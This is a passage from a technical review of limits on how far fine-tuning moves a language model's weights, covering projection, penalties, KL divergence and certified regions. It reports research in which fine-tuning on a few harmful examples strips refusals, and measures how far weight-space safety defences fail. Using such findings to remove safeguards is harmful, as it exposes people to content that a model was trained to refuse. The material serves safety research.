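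The trade-off also depends on which directions the penalty restricts. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) penalise movement of each LoRA weight in proportion to how sharply the loss on older kinds of data curves along it. A plain distance penalty restricts even the weights that don't affect the old loss. The weighted penalty leaves those free, so the model can learn more of the new task for the same amount of forgetting. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics, they found a better trade-off than with methods that ignore curvature, and the penalty's coefficient controlled the balance between learning and forgetting. But when Zhu and colleagues tried a rough version of this weighting for editing facts, it did no better than the plain limit on each weight.

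### The same hard limit, enforced in different ways

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, provide the closest recent test of how much a hard limit reduces task performance. They used models stored in 4-bit form, where each weight is stored as one of 16 levels and multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Many values round to the same level, so a weight can move within its rounding interval without changing the stored file. Keeping every weight inside its interval is a limit on each entry, with a radius that varies from weight to weight.

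One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 invented biographical facts, with and without projecting the weights back into their intervals after each step, and with everything else the same. Over three pairs of runs, the model recalled 58.9% of the facts with projection and 59.3% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.0, so a moderate loss from projection remains possible. Unrestricted training moved only 0.54% of the weights outside their intervals, so the limit affected few weights.

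The training method mattered far more than whether there was a limit. All the fine-tuned models in the next table stay within the same intervals. The last column gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages unrelated to the training data.

| Method | Facts recalled | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 |
| LoRA, clamped once at the end | 24.0% | 31.7 |
| The same, then more training with projection | 40.2% | 37.4 |
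| Projection at every step | 61.4% | 52.2 |
| tanh form, rank 16 | 44.4% | 33.4 |
| tanh form, rank 64 | 66.7% | 42.3 |

The tanh form passes a LoRA product through tanh and scales each entry to fit its interval. At rank 64, models trained this way recalled about as many facts as models trained with projection at every step, and their perplexity on other text rose less. Recall varied by 9 to 11 points between runs with both methods, so the gap in recall is not reliable, but the gap in perplexity is larger than its variation between runs. The tanh form also trained only 70 million parameters, while projection trained 1.4 billion, so this comparison doesn't show which way of enforcing the limit is better.

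On a second set of 1,164 facts, Liu and colleagues compared the tanh form with unrestricted LoRA of the same rank, each at its own best learning rate. LoRA recalled 95.5% and the tanh form 93.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. Their perplexity on LAMBADA was almost the same. LoRA diverged every time at the tanh form's best learning rate. The hard limit therefore made tuning easier, as it did for NB-LoRA.

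Clamping a finished update lowered LAMBADA perplexity in every run that had converged, but of the seven runs that had diverged, it improved one and made six worse. In the worst case, perplexity rose from about 7,000 to 2 million.

### No matched test of all four methods

No published experiment appears to compare projection, a fixed penalty, a barrier and an adaptive multiplier on the same language model at the same final distances. Gouk and colleagues compared projection with penalties, but on image classifiers and without matching the distances. Liu and colleagues' comparison did not include penalties, barriers or multipliers. The chance-constrained experiments compared a gradient filter with a multiplier, but limited the loss on safety examples instead of distance. Claims that one of the four methods generally reduces language models' task performance least therefore rest on theory or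 on results from other settings.

The design of *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), which compares optimisers, would suit such a test. It trains models with each optimiser at many learning rates, plots how much each model learned against how much it forgot, and keeps only the models that no other model from the same optimiser beats on both. This compares each optimiser's best results instead of its results at one arbitrary setting. A test of distance limits would also have to vary the radius or coefficient and record the final distance of every layer.

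Fine-tuning runs that move the parameters the same distance might still cause different amounts of forgetting. In their NB-LoRA runs on Hausa instructions, Sawada and Goyal also tried a term that rewards a larger Frobenius norm within the fixed spectral limit. As they strengthened the term, perplexity on wiki text improved from 20.1 to 19.1, while perplexity on the training data ended 0.4 higher. Encouraging a larger Frobenius norm thus reduced forgetting, probably because it spread the change over more directions.

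### Tasks whose solutions lie far away

A limit hurts performance most on tasks whose solutions lie far from the starting weights, and these are not always the tasks on which the starting model does worst. For example, two one-parameter tasks both start with a loss of 4.5. The first is the usual example, with curvature 1 and its best update at 3, and the second has curvature 9 and its best update at 1. A limit of 1 leaves a loss of 2 on the first task and 0 on the second. A limit of 0.5 leaves losses of 3.125 and 1.125.

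Under a fixed penalty, however, a small starting loss guarantees that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) proves a version of this bound for edits to a single layer. So the penalty can do little harm to performance on a task the model has already nearly solved.

Gouk and colleagues tested fine-tuning on images of dog breeds, birds and food, using the set-up from the DELTA paper. MARS projection scored 88.7%, 79.6% and 86.3%, and the L2 penalty scored 88.3%, 79.5% and 86.4%. They suspect the results were so close because these datasets overlap with ImageNet, so any method that keeps the weights near their starting values does well. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of edited facts from 32 to 512, the best model trained under a limit still got 72.9% of the edited facts right, but its accuracy on the other facts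 fell from 43.4% to 21.1%. Reaching the same success rate with more edits required the parameters to move further, or in more damaging ways.

The distance to a solution also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model recalled 25.4% of the invented facts after clamping, about the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but its LAMBADA perplexity rose by 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 for the smaller model. This result comes from a single run, and the two models also differ in architecture.

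Repeated fine-tuning under one limit reduces performance more on later tasks, because earlier updates have used up some of the room the weights have to move. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on sequences of tasks, each task left 78% to 85% of the room that the previous one had left. On an 8-billion-parameter model, recall of the newest task fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the sixth. Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation for that drop, because the team restored the room by rounding the weights again after every second task. Each run also rehearsed the earlier tasks. If a developer measures every update from the original weights, the same radius will probably still reduce performance more with each new task, unless the tasks need similar changes.

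## Whether a limit on weights limits what the model does

Developers who limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights often hope to limit changes in behaviour as well. A single layer's output provably changes little when its weights change little. Extending this to the model's behaviour requires assuming that these small changes stay small as they pass through the rest of the network, and that a model whose outputs have barely changed will behave almost as before. Either assumption can fail, depending on the network and the behaviour in question.

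### From weights to outputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix. If fine-tuning changes that matrix by an update with a spectral norm of at most r, the layer's output for x changes by at most r‖x‖, because the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

The next layer has changed weights too, and it also receives a changed input. Suppose a network has n layers whose starting matrices have spectral norms of at most B, and each layer's update has a spectral norm of at most r. Between the layers is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never enlarges a difference. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by B and add an error of its own. Over the whole network this gives

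change in output ≤ [(B + r)ⁿ − Bⁿ] · ‖x‖

The table shows this bound for r = 0.01 and an input of length 1.

| Layers | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 170 million |
| 100 | 1.70 | 8 × 10²⁹ |

The larger bounds are too loose to rule anything out. A real network will come nowhere near them, because every layer would have to stretch the same signal by the maximum amount to reach them.

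A first-order estimate is usually more realistic. Let s be one number that the network computes for a given prompt, such as its score for refusing minus its score for complying. For a small update δ,

s(θ0 + δ) − s(θ0) ≈ ∇s · δ

and the right-hand side is at most ‖∇s‖‖δ‖ in size. This uses the network's actual slope instead of a worst case for every layer, so it doesn't automatically explode with depth. However, it is only an approximation. If the curvature of s is at most H throughout the norm ball, the error can be as large as ½H‖δ‖², and H is generally unknown for a large network. Each prompt also has its own gradient, so an update that hardly affects one answer may change another.

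Even a guaranteed small change in a model's outputs can still change its behaviour a lot. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 51%, and "Sure", the start of a compliant answer, 49%. An update then moves two percentage points from "I" to "Sure". If the developer always takes the most likely token, the model goes from always refusing to always complying. If the developer samples tokens according to their probabilities, compliance rises by only about two percentage points.

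### Equal distance, different effects

The product ∇s · δ depends on the direction of the update as well as its length. In a model with N parameters, a random update typically changes s by about ‖∇s‖‖δ‖/√N, while an equally long update along the gradient changes it by ‖∇s‖‖δ‖. With 7 billion parameters, √N is about 84,000, so to first order the update along the gradient changes s about 84,000 times as much as a typical random one.

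Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving a model's weights the same distance in different directions. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Along random directions, scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight leaves the refusal score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. Along the most damaging direction they could find by gradient descent, the models lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance tried.

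Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version behaved much like a random one. Scores fell sooner along the direction produced by training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Ten steps of training on harmful examples taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Along that direction, refusals collapsed quickly, but the model kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

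The same paper proves a bound that holds in every direction, but only for a model with random noise added to its weights. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the noisy starting model has an average score of p, between 0 and 1. After an update of length ‖δ‖, the noisy model's average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Qwen's refusals, Chen, Wei and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score is then 83% after an update of length 0.001, 61% after 0.003 and 24% after 0.006.

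These distances are far too small for ordinary fine-tuning. A single step that moves each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of 0.84, about 280 times the distance at which the guarantee has fallen to 61%. The noise has a length of about 250, but the model still works because the noise points in a random direction.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described the flat region around an aligned model, meaning one trained to refuse harmful requests. They moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions, scaling the movement in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and counted how often each model failed to refuse 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing within a region around the starting weights, which they called the safety basin, and stopped almost all at once outside it. The models were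 completely broken once the movement exceeded half the norm of the weights.

The two studies disagree about whether abilities other than safety have basins. Peng and colleagues found that scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy peaked at the starting weights and declined gradually away from them, and concluded that the basin was unique to safety. Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too, and wider ones in larger models. They scored each answer as right or wrong, which can hide gradual change. When they measured the probability of the correct answers instead, the curves were smooth. They argue that the scoring only partly explains the basins, because inside a basin a model's working often changed while its answer stayed correct.

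A wide basin does not give a developer a safe radius for fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, and the share of 520 harmful requests that it failed to refuse rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 examples, the share reached 95.4%. Adding 100 safe examples to those 100 harmful ones kept the model inside the basin and preserved its refusals. This supports mixing safety data into fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that distance explains the different outcomes, since the two runs also moved the weights in different directions.

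*AsFT* (2025) formally defines a safety basin as the set of all weight movements, up to a chosen size along two random directions, that keep the rate of harmful responses below a threshold. Because the directions are random, a model can have a large basin under this definition and still stop refusing harmful requests after a short movement along a gradient.

A model's behaviour on some prompts changes even when its weights stay well inside the basin. Jailbreaks are prompts that attackers craft to get an aligned model to answer harmful requests. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to the weights made many jailbreaks fail. These changes made the model safer, at least until an attacker designs new prompts that work on the altered weights.

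### No separate direction for safety

If safety depended on a few directions in weight space, a developer could restrict changes along those and leave the rest free. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which alignment had changed each layer most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, on harmful answers and on a mixture of the two, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

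Keeping half of the directions retained about half of the update's squared length, whether the directions came from alignment or were random, but the effects differed. Before training on the mixture, the smallest Qwen model had 47% accuracy on school mathematics and a harm score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. After training, it scored 55% and 1.80 with the alignment directions, and 52% and 1.68 with random directions. The alignment directions therefore strengthened both useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that restricting these directions controls how much behaviour changes, but not whether the change is harmful.

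Another test compared the main directions of different updates. Those from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with the reversal of alignment. We would expect the opposite if safety had its own set of directions. These tests cover only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a more complicated structure of its own.

Defences based on such directions, including AsFT and SafeLoRA, have worked inconsistently. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in, then measured how often the models responded harmfully to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With AsFT, the rate was 7% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but 95% for one with 8 billion, higher than the larger model's 87% after ordinary fine-tuning. With SafeLoRA, the rate was 9% for the larger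 Llama model and 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

### Sudden changes inside the limit

A model's behaviour can change sharply even when training is stable. Suppose the model in the one-parameter example refuses a request while δ is below 0.7 and complies above it. With projection, a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, δ moves smoothly through 0.30, 0.57 and 0.81 to 1. The model stops refusing at the third step, before δ reaches the limit. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 delays the change until the 27th step but does not make it gradual.

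Conversely, an undamped Lagrange multiplier made δ swing between 1.43 and 0.91 before it settled. That training is unstable and repeatedly breaks the limit, yet the model complies throughout because δ never falls back below 0.7. Damping can stop the swings, but the developer can find the change in behaviour at 0.7 only by testing the model during training, including at distances well inside the limit.

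Such tests can miss signs that a model is becoming less likely to refuse if they record only whether it refused. Wang, Shi and colleagues also tracked the average probability of words typical of refusals while they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data containing harmful examples. Both this probability and the refusal rate fell as training went on. A developer who monitors the probability may see it approach the threshold at which the model stops refusing. However, this experiment recorded results only once per pass through the data, so it cannot show whether an individual answer changed over a few steps or over hundreds.

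### Output divergence as a yardstick

A developer can measure the change in a model's outputs directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For one prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) the fine-tuned model's. Then

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability.

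Unlike weight distance, KL bounds how much a model's behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any kind of answer, such as a refusal, can change by at most √(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 for a prompt therefore allows a change of at most ten percentage points. This bound applies only when answers are sampled. In the example where "I" fell from 51% to 49%, the KL is just 0.0008, yet the most likely answer changes completely.

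The bound also weakens for long answers, because the KL of a whole answer is the sum of the average KLs of its tokens. An average of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens adds up to 0.5, which allows a change of up to 50 percentage points.

*RL's Razor* (2025) tested whether KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less at similar performance on the new task, but plotting forgetting against KL put both methods on the same curve. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). *RL's Razor* measured KL only on prompts from the new task, yet that measurement still predicted losses on old tasks.

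To check that KL mattered rather than the training method, *RL's Razor* constructed the answers that would solve the new task with the smallest possible KL. Supervised training on these answers gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning.

Weight distance has been less informative for comparing different methods. In the experiments on selective projection decay, it tracked accuracy on other kinds of images across runs of that method, but not when that method was compared with L2-SP.

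KL does not always predict forgetting well either. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 (R² = 0.27) between KL and forgetting across its language models, training methods and datasets. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may have hidden part of the relationship, but the evidence for the near-perfect fit came mostly from synthetic tasks.

KL also depends on which prompts the developer tests. Two models can agree on every tested prompt and differ on others. Averaging can also hide a large change on a single prompt. If 99 prompts have a KL of 0 and one has a KL of 2, the average is 0.02. Developers can measure weight distance without sampling prompts, and a distance of zero guarantees identical behaviour on every prompt.

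### Divergence on a few tokens

The strength of a KL penalty is hard to choose. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained on data containing harmful examples, a weak penalty on all tokens failed to preserve refusals, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. Their method, PACT, applies the penalty only to tokens associated with refusals.

To find these tokens, they gave the aligned model harmful questions and compared its token probabilities with those of its base model. The 50 tokens whose probability rose most with alignment included "I", "'m", "cannot" and "Such". Raising these tokens' scores in the base model cut its rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them instead raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same with 50 random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 points.

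The full method has several other parts, and the table shows the results as they are added one at a time. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to sort news by topic on data in which 10% of the examples are harmful.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful responses, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only on refusal tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Plus more weight on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
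| Plus a reference that ignores the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Plus weaker correction later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the right tokens contributed little on its own, and the largest gain came from correcting the reference. On a harmful training example, the starting model is given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, so it no longer gives refusal tokens a high probability. Matching its predictions at that point preserves little safety. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the starting model makes when the prompt is hidden. Task accuracy hardly varied between the rows, so this table does not show that a penalty on all tokens reduces usefulness.

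On mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7% and harmful responses from 7.0% to 94.5%. With PACT, accuracy reached 80.9% and harmful responses 29.5%, so it kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and prevented most of the rise in harmful responses. The team used a penalty coefficient of 3, and above 5 the penalty began to interfere with the task. PACT does not cap capability, because a model that is likely to begin with "I cannot" may still have the knowledge to answer.

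### Certified regions

A developer can start from the required behaviour and calculate how far each weight may move, rather than choosing a distance and hoping that behaviour stays acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a range around each starting weight such that every model within those ranges meets a requirement on an old task. Fine-tuning can then use any data and any optimiser, as long as it clamps each weight to its range.

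The proof relies on interval bounds. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight of 2, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight of 3. If each weight can move by 0.1 and the input is 1, the hidden value lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the output between 2.9 × 1.9 = 5.51 and 3.1 × 2.1 = 6.51. Every network within these limits therefore meets a requirement that the output be above 5. For a classifier, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct category with the highest possible score for each of the others. If the correct category still scores highest, no model within the limits can get that example wrong.

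The method finds a large box by expanding the ranges while a Lagrange multiplier enforces the accuracy requirement. It then checks the final box separately. This check covers only the examples used, so a guarantee for new examples must subtract a margin. With 1,000 independent held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 90% on the sample then guarantees about 86% on new examples of the same kind.

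Interval bounds become loose in deep networks because they treat related values as if they varied independently. If a hidden value h lies between 1.9 and 2.1, then h − h is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Errors from early layers pass through the most layers, so the method may have to freeze the early layers almost completely.

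This is why the tests on language models covered so little of each network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze existing models and certified only a small classifier that used the models' numerical representations of text. When they adapted hate-speech classifiers to new datasets, the certified updates sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new data, and the guarantees on the original data were well above trivial levels. None of these experiments certified updates to all the weights of a large language model.

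In one test, the box kept growing for 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task were smaller ones from early in the run. The optimisation had widened the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output while leaving the important weights almost fixed.

For example, suppose weights a and b can move by up to α and β, and performance on the old task stays acceptable within any box with 10α + 0.1β ≤ 1. The box with the largest area has α = 0.05 and β = 5. If the new task requires a to move by 0.08, a box with α = 0.09 and β = 1 is better because it allows that move, although its area is less than half as large.

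Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stopped early and saved several boxes. A small sample of data from the next task helped even more, because the method could use it to decide which weights to leave free. In a test on handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%. The best similar adjustment without future data reached 39%.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the method to agents that move around small grids. In Frozen Lake the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect only the safe apples. The developer labels the unsafe actions in every position. If the agent's weights stay inside the certified box and it always takes its most probable action, it never chooses an unsafe one on the original map.

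To certify this, SafeAdapt requires the safe actions to have a large enough total probability. If a position has two safe actions, their total must exceed two-thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one-third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most probable action must be safe.

The agents then learned a second map. The soft penalty in this comparison is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most in the weights that mattered for the first task. Results are averages over ten runs.

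| Result | No limit | Soft penalty | Certified box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, safe routes on the old map | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, success on the new map | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, safe choices in risky positions, old map | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, reward on the new map | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Here the hard limit preserved safety without reducing performance on the new task, but on the largest Frozen Lake grid, 8 by 8, performance on the new map dropped modestly. The guarantee covers only the old map and requires a complete list of risky positions. Nobody could write such a list for a language model's possible conversations. Anisimov and colleagues also expect the boxes to become too restrictive in larger networks.

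### Ten fine-tunes in a row

A limit on distance can fail completely if each round of fine-tuning measures it from the previous model. Ten rounds, each limited to a distance r, can leave the model 10r from the original if they all move it in the same direction, or √10 · r (about 3.2r) if their directions are all perpendicular to each other. In the one-parameter example, with a limit of 1 per round, three rounds take δ to 1, 2 and then 3, the same result as training without a limit.

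Relative limits also accumulate. If each round can move the weights by 1% of their current norm, ten rounds can move them by about 10.5% of the original norm.

The remedy is to measure every update from the original weights. The model then stays within r of them after any number of rounds, although later tasks have less room to change it. Everyone who fine-tunes the model needs access to the original weights. Suppose one company adapts an open model and a second company adapts the result. Each can truthfully report a distance of r from the model it received, but the final model can be 2r from the original.

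When a limit applies to the KL of each round, the total KL can grow faster than the number of rounds, because for small changes KL grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose the limit is 0.02 per round, and a model refuses a request 90% of the time. Ten rounds that each lower the log-odds of refusal by 0.4 would all stay within the limit. After them, the model refuses only 14% of the time, and its KL from the original is about 1.45, more than 70 times the limit for a single round.

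Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle repeated fine-tuning with certified regions in two ways. In the first, they calculate a new box after each task and keep only its overlap with the earlier boxes. Every later model then meets all the earlier requirements, but the permitted region can only shrink. In the second, they store examples from old tasks and, when the model can't learn a new task well enough, calculate a new box around its current weights. Each new box has to meet the requirements on the stored examples, but because the centre moves, there is no fixed limit on the distance from the original weights.
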